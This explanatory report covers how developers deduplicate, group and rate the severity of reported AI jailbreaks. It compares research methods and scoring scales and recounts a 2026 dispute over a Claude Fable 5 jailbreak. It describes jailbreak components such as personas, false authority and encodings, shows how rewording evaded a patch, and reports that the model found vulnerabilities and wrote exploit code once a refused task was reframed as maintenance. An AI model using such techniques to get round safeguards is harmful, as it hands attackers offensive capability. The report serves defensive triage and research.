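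A developer could build a test set from its own triage decisions. Each time triagers confirm a duplicate, they would record both reports and the reason for linking them. After a few hundred decisions, the developer could hide the newest links and measure how often each method finds them in its first five suggestions. It would score links based on shared techniques separately from those based on shared behaviours. To catch duplicates that no tool had suggested, someone would also have to search by hand for matches to a random sample of new reports. The test set would need regular updates, since the results for Eclipse and Mozilla changed within six years and AI models change much faster.

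## Grouping near-duplicate jailbreaks

A jailbreak prompt usually combines a request for forbidden content with a technique for getting it past the safeguards. Grouping jailbreaks by technique therefore requires a measure of similarity that the request doesn't distort. Researchers have compared jailbreaks by their wording, their components, their effects inside the model, and the requests and models on which they succeed.

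### Similar wording

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, used edit distance to compare 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites over the previous year. They linked any two prompts with a similarity above 0.5, then used a standard algorithm to find groups of prompts with many links to each other. This produced 131 groups, over 90% of which had fewer than nine prompts. These small groups circulated for 42 days on average and the larger ones for 208 days, perhaps because people copy and adapt the prompts that work.

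Edit distance suited these prompts because they were long. If a 500-word template contains a 10-word request, replacing the request changes only about 2% of the text, so prompts that use the same template stay together. If the technique is one sentence and the request is a paragraph, edit distance will group the prompts by request instead. Translating a prompt into French also makes it look like a new jailbreak, even though the technique is the same.

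The results also depend on the threshold, which Shen and colleagues chose by trial. Suppose a heavily reworded copy of a jailbreak has a similarity of 0.45 to the original, while two unrelated jailbreaks score 0.55 because both include the same page of boilerplate rules. No threshold handles both pairs correctly. A threshold of 0.4 groups both pairs, 0.6 groups neither, and 0.5 groups only the unrelated pair.

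A developer can choose the threshold by testing it on pairs that people have already labelled. The malware dataset *APT-ClaritySet* (2025) chose strict thresholds such as 0.9999 this way, and still removed 10,477 near-duplicates from 22,035 programs. A threshold this strict works when only a small detail, such as an internet address, has changed, but it would miss most reworded jailbreaks.

Another option is to record several levels of sameness. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. It combined the malicious skills from 11 public collections and counted the distinct ones at three levels.

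| Level | Two skills match if | Distinct skills or families |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8,414 |
| Exact | their contents are identical | 7,562 |
| Normalised | they are identical after a program tidies spaces and line breaks | 7,539 |
| Structural | their templates have a similarity of at least 0.68 | 4,588 |

For the structural level, a program replaced names, web addresses and similar details with placeholders. It then combined five measures of textual similarity, giving the most weight to shared three-word sequences. This method found reuse that the stricter levels missed. Two of the collections shared no skills even after normalisation, but 26 structural families included skills from both. Those families covered 42% of the distinct skills in one collection and 63% in the other.

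A skill could join a family by resembling any one member, which can create the same misleading chains that occur with duplicate links. Wang and colleagues flagged only 15 families for possible chaining, but one was the largest, with 146 skills. They also showed a language model 72 pairs of skills, each pair from a single family, without the similarity scores, and it judged that every pair shared a template. This is good evidence that the families were not too broad. The test can't measure how many related skills ended up in different families, and 3,219 of the 4,588 families had only one member.

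Wang and colleagues warn that jailbreak reports with the same template do not necessarily use the same method of attack. Testers often reuse their own boilerplate, so grouping reports by text similarity may partly group them by who wrote them.

### Shared building blocks

A triager can avoid some of these problems by listing the techniques in each jailbreak and comparing the lists. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 components. Of these, 23 present the request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document; 21 add to the prompt, for example a persona or a false claim of authority; 17 transform the text, for example by encoding it; and 6 are follow-up messages. The components have more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

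To compare two jailbreaks, the team first removes any component that every jailbreak in the set uses, since it can't help to tell them apart. The similarity of what remains is the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = number of components in both ÷ number of components in either

Suppose one jailbreak uses a story, a persona and an encoding, and another uses a story, a persona and a follow-up message. They share two of four components, so their overlap is 0.5. If every jailbreak in the set uses a persona, leaving it out of the comparison means the two share one of three components, and their overlap falls to 0.33.

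The team then estimates how many distinct jailbreaks the set contains:

effective number = (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² ÷ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ *w*ⱼ *ρ*ᵢⱼ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of jailbreak *i*, and *ρ*ᵢⱼ is its overlap with jailbreak *j*, which is 1 when *i* and *j* are the same jailbreak. FAR.AI weights each jailbreak by its estimated probability of passing a quick screening test and then a longer one, so jailbreaks that fail get a weight of zero.

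Suppose four reports each have a weight of 1. Three have identical components, and the fourth shares none of them. The numerator is 4² = 16. Each of the three identical reports adds 3 to the denominator, because it overlaps fully with itself and with the other two. The fourth adds 1, so the effective number is 16/10 = 1.6. If each pair of the three overlaps by only 0.5, each report in the three adds 2 to the denominator, and the effective number is 16/7, or about 2.3.

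A triager would probably count two distinct jailbreaks in the set with three identical reports. The formula gives 1.6 because one technique accounts for most of the weight. With ten identical reports and one unrelated report, the effective number would be 121/101, or about 1.2. A developer that used the formula to count open flaws would see the count fall as more copies of an old jailbreak arrived. Giving each group the same total weight, split equally among its reports, fixes this. If the three identical reports get a weight of one third each and the unrelated report gets a weight of 1, the effective number is exactly 2.

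The formula also limits how high the count can go. For *N* equally weighted jailbreaks with an average overlap of *r* between pairs, it becomes

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

which never exceeds 1/*r*. This matters for large sets. The combinations that the experienced tester chose included 385 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the random ones included 63 and 18. (The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.) If the 385 had an average overlap of just 0.1, they would count as about 10 distinct jailbreaks.

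Timm and colleagues did not correct those totals for overlap, but they did correct their estimate of the cost of finding a jailbreak, which they multiplied by a redundancy factor. This factor is the effective number calculated as if no two jailbreaks overlapped, divided by the effective number with overlap included. It would be 2.5 for the set with three identical reports and 1.75 for the set with partial overlap. The factor seems more useful for counting flaws than for estimating costs, because an attacker who tries jailbreaks at random is as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks.

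Other evidence suggests that many of these jailbreaks were redundant. Timm and colleagues compared success rates for the random and hand-picked jailbreaks across the two vulnerable models and five areas of harm. The rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the tester was mostly exploiting weak points that random search had also found. But the correlation only reflects which models and topics were weak, and different techniques can exploit the same weak topic.

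Jaccard overlap also treats every component as equally important. In FAR.AI's tests, the components that the tester favoured raised success rates, while some that only the random search used had almost no effect or lowered them. A reporter could add two useless components to a known one-component jailbreak, which would cut the overlap to a third and perhaps earn a second bounty. A triager can guard against this by removing components one at a time, rerunning the prompt, and comparing only the components that affect its success.

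FAR.AI's team already knew the components of its jailbreaks because its software had assembled them. For an outside report, somebody has to identify the components. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) offer a set of labels for prompt injections, with six classes based on which part of the text the attacker manipulates, such as the apparent source of an instruction, the reason for obeying it, or the situation the text describes. They applied the labels to thousands of attacks from 20 public datasets and found that an attack usually combines several techniques from only a few classes.

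A list of known components may also cover most new jailbreaks. Dabas et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, extracted components from 32 attack papers published over two years. They could largely describe unseen attacks as combinations of a few components from earlier attacks, and the descriptions improved as the list grew. If this holds for the reports developers receive, most jailbreaks reported as new will be combinations of known components, and a bounty programme will need a rule for whether a new combination counts as a new flaw.

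### Similar activity inside the model

Developers can also compare a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, did this on four small open models, using 12 to 14 jailbreak types that worked on each. They ran each harmful request with and without a jailbreak and subtracted one set of activations from the other. This removes much of the effect of the request's topic, which is a major problem for text measures.

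Prompts that used the same technique clustered together, even for a technique that adds a different string of meaningless characters to each prompt. Nothing in the wording of those prompts would show that they were related.

Ball and colleagues then averaged the differences for each technique to get a "jailbreak vector". Vectors for different techniques mostly had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. When the team subtracted one technique's vector from the model's activations while it was answering, jailbreaks of other types usually stopped working too. Among jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14% with every vector, and usually to below 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered the rate only to between 57% and 71%.

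These results suggest that each technique belongs in its own group if we go by the clusters, but that almost all of them belong in one group if techniques that share a fix count as duplicates. The fixes may overlap because subtracting any of the vectors makes the model more likely to refuse. In that case, the experiment mainly shows that every jailbreak has to overcome refusal, which doesn't help much in deciding which reports are duplicates.

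The single group also doesn't seem to cover all jailbreaks. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 paper on defences that adjust activations in this way, reports that existing ones fail on unseen attacks because they learn from a fixed set of jailbreaks.

Activations may be more useful for deciding where else to test a jailbreak. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models by how similarly they represented 10,000 ordinary prompts. Jailbreaks transferred well between all the most similar models, and strong jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar ones. A developer that confirms a jailbreak on one model could therefore test the most similar models first. An outside organisation that coordinates reports could not do this for closed models because it lacks access to their activations.

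### Similar patterns of success

Outsiders can still see which requests and models a jailbreak works on. If two jailbreaks succeed and fail on the same requests and models, they may exploit the same weakness even if their wording is completely different.

The main difficulty is that some models and topics are easier to attack with any technique. The table gives invented success rates for two jailbreaks.

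| | Model 1, drugs | Model 1, malware | Model 2, drugs | Model 2, malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak based on a story | 80% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Jailbreak based on code | 60% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Average of all jailbreaks | 65% | 60% | 5% | 5% |

The success rates of the two jailbreaks have a correlation of 0.92, mainly because both work much better on Model 1. Subtracting each column's average changes the correlation to −0.75. The story jailbreak works relatively well for drugs and the code jailbreak for malware, so the two probably exploit different weaknesses.

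Success patterns seem to carry information about technique. Timm and colleagues found that some components raised success rates across both vulnerable models and all five areas of harm, while others helped only in some cases. But measuring a pattern takes many attempts. The first stage of FAR.AI's test used 40 requests per model, so testing one new report on four models would take at least 160 attempts. A well-defended model may refuse every request, in which case its results add no information.

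Grading errors can also make identical jailbreaks look different. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders and counted a response as a success only if all three agreed. On 600 hand-labelled responses, this method counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. The miss rate was 11% for cyberattacks and 33% for biology. The human labels also contained mistakes. Reviewers who relabelled the disputed responses without seeing the earlier verdicts agreed with the graders on 16 of 74 apparent misses.

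If two identical jailbreaks succeed on every request but the graders miss 23.6% of successes at random, their graded results will match on only 64% of requests. The same errors affect which jailbreaks count as universal. FAR.AI's test required success on at least 75% of requests in one area of harm, so a jailbreak that really worked on 95% would score about 73% on average and usually fall short. The graders probably miss fewer of the detailed answers that strong jailbreaks produce, since 385 of the 500 hand-picked combinations did pass for Grok 4.5. Still, the published totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

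Little public data exists for testing this approach. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench* page gives results for each of 2,001 test items but covers only five jailbreak methods. 0DIN's *LLM rankings* count the distinct vulnerabilities that succeed over 80% of the time on each model and the ones that models share. These counts help compare models, but grouping jailbreaks requires results for each jailbreak.

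### Testing groups with a fix

A group is useful to a developer if a fix made from one member also blocks the others. A group based on wording can be too broad for this, even when its members are nearly identical. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's November 2023 update to ChatGPT cut the success rate to below 10% for about 71% of the jailbreak prompts they tested. They then reworded the most effective prompts. Changing 1% of the words raised the success rate from 48% to 52%, changing 5% raised it to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. Edit distance would put all of these versions in one group, but OpenAI's update blocked the reworded prompts less often than the originals.

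Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tried to make fixes that generalise better. They used six types of jailbreak, including encoded requests and conversations that escalate gradually. For each type, they gave the defence one successful example and had a language model write about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a safeguard classifier on the imitations and on harmless prompts.

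The classifier reduced the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types by 99.6% on average. It reduced the success rate of altered versions, such as those with a different encoding or an extra instruction, by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Without the imitations, about 12% of all the test jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% with the full set. These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that a few examples can be enough to block a class of jailbreaks.

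How far a fix generalised also depended on its type. Peng and colleagues blocked jailbreaks with text patterns that a language model had written. This worked well on new jailbreaks of the same types but much less well on altered versions. A developer that relies on text patterns therefore needs narrower groups than one that retrains a classifier.

The experiment gives much less information about whether the six types belonged in separate groups, because the classifier learned from examples of all six at once. To find out, a developer could build a fix from examples of one type, then test it on other jailbreaks of that type and on the other five types. If the fix blocked most of the other types, the groups would be too narrow. If it failed on other jailbreaks of its own type, that group would be too broad.

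Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on malicious skills, training a simple text classifier on some structural families and testing it on others. Its average F1-score for malicious and harmless skills was 0.916, compared with 0.932 when they split the skills at random, so family boundaries hardly mattered for this fix. When they tested it on skills from collections it had not trained on, the score fell to 0.665. The classifier still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones, so looking only at blocked attacks would have made this fix seem to generalise extremely well.

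Later work suggests that fixes need regular updates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a detector could keep up through continuous retraining because jailbreak techniques changed slowly, but the detector would do poorly if an entirely new technique appeared. The paper therefore adds a second monitor, which looks for prompts, whatever their wording, that consistently produce harmful outputs when combined with a harmful request. Gradual change is also a reason to build fixes from a group's recent members, since they may have little in common with the first report.

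Dabas et al. trained models on varied combinations of components rather than on individual attacks, which substantially improved resistance to unseen jailbreaks. Both the number of components covered and the amount of data mattered. A developer using this method could spend less effort sorting reports into groups and more on checking whether each report contains an unfamiliar component.

### Scoring groups against human labels

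Making a fix for every group is slow, so developers will also want to compare an automatic grouping with one made by hand. B-cubed scores measure how well the two match, one report at a time, using a form of precision and recall for groups.

- A report's *precision* is the share of reports in its automatic group that use the same technique according to the human labels.
- A report's *recall* is the share of all reports with its technique that are in its automatic group.

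Both shares include the report itself, and the overall scores are the averages across all reports.

Suppose people have labelled reports 1 to 4 as using an old technique and report 5 as using a new one. One tool puts all five in a single group. Reports 1 to 4 each have a precision of 4/5, and report 5 has a precision of 1/5, so the average precision is 0.68. Recall is 1 because the tool keeps all reports of the same technique together. Another tool makes three groups, with reports 1 and 2 in the first, reports 3 and 4 in the second, and report 5 alone in the third. Its precision is 1. Its recall is 1/2 for each of the first four reports and 1 for the fifth, so the average recall is 0.6.

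| | Precision | Recall | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five reports merged | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Old technique split in two | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The tool that merged everything has the higher F1-score, although it hid the only new technique. A version of the score called F0.5 gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

With this formula, merging all the reports scores 0.73 and splitting the old technique scores 0.88. A developer could also report separately how often the tool puts a new technique in an old group, since that error affects few reports and an average can easily hide it.

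Other scores adjust for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does for labels. Damianakis and Psounis used one to test whether embeddings could group attacks by technique. They instructed an embedding model to represent how a prompt was constructed rather than what it asked for, then grouped the results without using labels. The groups' agreement with their human-verified labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, clearly better than with the same model without the instruction. This is encouraging because ordinary embeddings tend to group prompts by topic, but the agreement is too low to justify closing reports automatically.

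### Why a wrong merge costs more

As with duplicate labels, wrongly merging jailbreaks can leave a new technique unfixed, while wrongly splitting them mostly wastes work. Two people may build overlapping fixes for one technique, but they will probably notice the connection when one fix stops both sets of prompts.

Some researchers therefore design their tools to merge only clear duplicates. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, uses a language model to remove duplicates from a list of attack methods. It instructs the model to group two methods only if a coding agent would write essentially the same tool for both, and to leave doubtful cases ungrouped.

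A developer can calculate how confident it should be before merging. If *M* is the cost of a wrong merge and *S* is the cost of a wrong split, merging has the lower expected cost when

probability that the reports match > *M* ÷ (*M* + *S*).

If a wrong merge does 50 times as much harm as a wrong split, the developer should merge reports only when it is more than 98% sure they belong together. Rerunning the prompts from merged reports after each fix would reduce the harm from wrong merges. If that harm fell to four times that of a wrong split, 80% confidence would be enough.

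## How serious a flaw is

*Severity* is how much harm a flaw can do, and *priority* is how soon someone should deal with it. The photo editor's crash was severe but could wait. A misspelt company name on the opening screen harms nobody, but the company may still fix it the same afternoon.

Security teams have often treated severity as if it were priority. For nearly two decades they have scored vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and many organisations, including the US government, use the score to set repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the usual score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability, whether attackers can reach the affected machine, and what the machine is for. The article cites research in which choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone worked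 no better than choosing at random.

Newer methods supply some of the missing information. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The US agency CISA has replaced score-based deadlines with a decision framework, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC).

Priority depends on circumstances for flaws in AI models just as much as for software bugs. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's live systems. The model's developer can judge what the jailbreak makes the model do, but often only the company using the model knows which systems it can access.

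### Predicting severity from a report's text

Researchers have been trying to automate severity ratings since at least 2008, when Menzies and Marcus published *Automated Severity Assessment of Software Defect Reports*. They used reports from NASA's issue tracker to train a program to recognise words typical of each severity level. NASA's test engineers differed in experience and in how long they spent on each fault, so a second rating from the program was useful even if it was sometimes wrong.

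Lamkanfi, Demeyer and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting the Severity of a Reported Bug*, simplified the task to separating severe bugs from minor ones. They left out reports marked "normal", because that was the default setting and many reporters never changed it. Their method, naive Bayes, starts with the odds that a report is severe and adjusts them for each word:

new odds = old odds × (share of severe reports with the word ÷ share of minor reports with the word)

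Suppose "crash" appears in 20% of severe reports and 2% of minor ones, while "colour" appears in 1% and 4%. If a report containing both words starts at even odds of being severe, "crash" multiplies those odds by 10 and "colour" divides them by 4, giving 2.5 to 1, or a 71% chance that the bug is severe. With about 500 training reports per class, precision and recall were between 65% and 75% for Mozilla and Eclipse, and between 70% and 85% for the desktop software GNOME.

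This approach would probably do worse on jailbreak reports. The word "crash" in a bug report describes what went wrong, but the most alarming words in a jailbreak report usually describe what the tester asked for. A report that names several nerve agents would look severe even if the model had only repeated an encyclopaedia article.

The accuracy figures also assume that the original labels were right. Tian, Ali and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption in *On the Unreliability of Bug Severity Data* by comparing duplicate reports, which should have the same severity because they describe the same bug. In data from OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse, about 51% of duplicate reports had inconsistent labels.

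Disagreement on that scale limits the score that any tool can get. Suppose all the duplicates come in pairs, the two reports have different ratings in 51% of pairs, and a tool gives both reports in a pair the same rating. The tool must be wrong about at least one report in each of those pairs, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − 0.51 ÷ 2, or about 75%, however good the tool is. Tian and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that allows for unreliable labels, and by that measure existing tools reached 77% to 86% agreement with people. They cautioned that bugs with duplicates may not be typical of all bugs.

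### How far apart two scorers can be

Ordinary severity labels come with little guidance, so some disagreement is to be expected. CVSS was supposed to reduce it by breaking severity into smaller questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and calculating the score from the answers.

One answer can still change the score a lot. For example, an attacker might be able to exploit a vulnerability over the internet, without a password or any action by the victim, and gain complete control of a program. Under CVSS 3.1, that vulnerability scores 9.8 ("critical") if the scorer considers the attack easy and 8.1 ("high") if they consider it complex.

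In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score some common types of vulnerability and found that they disagreed on several of the CVSS questions. In a follow-up with 59 of the participants, 68% gave the same vulnerabilities different severity ratings than before. Most participants knew that CVSS had problems but still found it useful.

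The people who find a flaw and the makers of the software can also disagree about how serious it is. In November 2026, OpenJDK and Oracle rated a serious Java vulnerability 8.1, while the researchers who found it rated it 9.2, according to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell virtual patch* (2026). The makers used CVSS 3.1 and the researchers used CVSS 4.0, so the gap may come partly from the formula. Only the researchers' score counts as critical, so a customer who fixes only critical bugs would have fixed this one if they went by that score, but not if they went by the makers'.

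CVSS 3.1 partly accounts for unreliable attacks. It rates an attack's complexity as either low or high, and the high rating covers attacks that the attacker must repeat to win a race between two parts of a program. Because there are only two ratings, an attack that works half of the time and one that works once in 1,000 attempts may get the same score.

### Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks

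Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026 and still called it an early draft in late November. The company wrote it with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, access to models with strong hacking skills. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Scores low | Scores high |
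|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks or targets does the technique work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
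| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a basic database attack of the kind found in tutorials (CJS-0).

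Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, which explains why it adds the scores. If a point on any axis multiplies the risk by some fixed factor, adding points is the same as multiplying those factors, because log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*. But this works only if a point for discoverability multiplies the risk about as much as a point for capability gain, which would be hard to establish from the small number of known attacks.

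Scorers may raise the provisional level but never lower it. The draft gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, no repair is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another open flaw. This rule lets scorers correct for something important that the formula misses, and it keeps a developer who wants a lower level from reducing it. A developer could still give low scores on the four axes to begin with.

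The scale also mixes severity with priority. Capability gain and breadth describe how much harm the jailbreak could do, while the other two axes describe how soon it could happen. Combining them helps someone decide what to fix first, but it means the level can change even when the jailbreak hasn't. The discoverability score is zero while a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak secret, and rises to the maximum if the reporter posts it online. A tracker should therefore store all four scores, so that if a leak raises the level, the record shows which score changed.

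The reproduction rate affects severity mainly through ease of weaponization, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says should be low for a jailbreak that needs many retries. The capability gain score also falls if only some of the model's outputs work and it takes an expert to tell which, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. However, the draft allows scorers to raise the severity level for a single extremely dangerous output even if the technique is unreliable.

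Counting retries as human effort seems wrong when a script can do them. Dozens of automated attempts might take an attacker less time than writing one clever prompt. Retries are an obstacle only if something makes them difficult or risky, such as monitoring that detects the failures and closes the account. The score should depend on whether the attacker has to think between attempts and how likely the developer is to notice the attempts.

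### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free logging component that a huge number of Java programs use, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and it had found Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker could have broken into a huge number of undefended servers. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it gives the same output for the same old code, the capability gain is zero, because security scanners already detect Log4Shell. The scoring stops there, and the result is CJS-0.

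This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but a severity level then makes sense only with a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Old ratings also become unsuitable for training a severity predictor, since a report correctly marked "critical" one year might be correctly marked "informational" two years later.

Comparing a jailbroken model with other tools becomes a more serious problem when several models improve together. Suppose two companies release models that can find equally obscure vulnerabilities, and someone jailbreaks both. If each jailbroken model counts as an existing tool, each company can point to the other's model and give its own jailbreak a score of zero, even though attackers are much better off than before either release. The comparison should therefore exclude other models' unfixed jailbreaks, or use only the tools available before any of the models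 came out.

### Four other scales

A few days before Anthropic proposed its criteria, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed its own in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which uses four axes.

- *Universality* is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many prompts in one field, or across several fields.
- *Depth* is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task.
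- *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could get it elsewhere.
- *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Three of these axes roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth is the useful addition, because a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps, and a jailbreak that produces one bad answer may fail when an agent has to stay jailbroken for hundreds of steps. CNAS does not combine the axes into a score. It wants the US government to reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models, and then make the assessment.

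0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform, does use a formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives it as

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *D*)

where *V* is the share of tested companies affected, *M* the share of tested models affected, *R* the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, and *D* a rating of the output, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 companies' models, 10 of 31 models and half of the subjects, with an output rating of 0.8. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.24), or about 5.9. A jailbreak that gets the top output rating on every subject, but works on only one of the 31 models, scores about 6.5.

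0DIN scores a jailbreak higher if it works on many companies' models, whereas Anthropic's scale lowers the score if other models can already do the same thing. Both choices are reasonable, because 0DIN has to decide how much a technique is worth to a buyer who cares about the whole industry, while Anthropic wants to know how much worse its own model has made things. But a triager cannot convert a score from one scale to the other.

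Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems depends heavily on who is affected. A manipulated answer has low severity if it reaches only the person who manipulated the model, and higher severity if it reaches other users or influences decisions about them. This works well for prompt injection, where the victims are other users. But most jailbreaks get a low rating, including some that might be critical on Anthropic's scale, because their victims are outside the jailbreaker's session.

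The security organisation OWASP has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that covers poisoned training data and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. Version 0.5 averaged a CVSS score with a second score based on ten features of an AI agent, such as its autonomy and its access to tools, and then adjusted the result for the level of threat. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, reports that the system had reached version 0.8 by July 2026 and incorporated SSVC's decision trees.

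None of these scales asks for a reproduction rate as a number.

| Scale | Where the reproduction rate enters |
|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | Whether the attack is complex, yes or no |
| Anthropic's draft | Retries lower ease of weaponization, and unreliable output lowers capability gain |
| CNAS | Only indirectly, through how many people can reproduce the jailbreak |
| 0DIN | In deciding whether a model or subject counts as affected |
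| Microsoft | No separate criterion |
| OWASP, version 0.5 | Unpredictable behaviour is one of the ten features that raise an agent's score |

OWASP treats an agent as more dangerous if it is unpredictable, while Anthropic treats a jailbreak as less dangerous if it works unpredictably. The two views are consistent because an unpredictable agent is harder for its owner to control and an unpredictable jailbreak is harder for an attacker to use. Still, two triagers could adjust the severity in different directions for the same 10% failure rate. It would be safer to record the rate beside the severity score and let each user decide what it means for them.

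### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement over how serious a flaw was led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is extremely good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations.

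Within days, researchers at Amazon found a simple way around Fable 5's safeguards. They took a security task the model had refused and described it as routine maintenance. The model then identified several vulnerabilities in the code they gave it. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not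 check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

The administration held that the jailbreak was dangerous and that Anthropic had not taken it seriously. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks added that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

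Anthropic disputed both points. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as narrow and said it had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

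Most of the outside security specialists who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) reports her view that defenders need exactly this kind of help and that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for them. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, they argued that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good".

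CNAS was more neutral, regarding the severity as unresolved and blaming the lack of a standing process for assessing such reports. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the government had used powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI systems.

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. The administration and Anthropic had already fallen out over military use of Anthropic's models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials also told Fox Business they had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order. A formal severity scale might have narrowed the argument, but it could not have made the two sides trust each other.

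The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new safeguard classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center agreed that both were extremely strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

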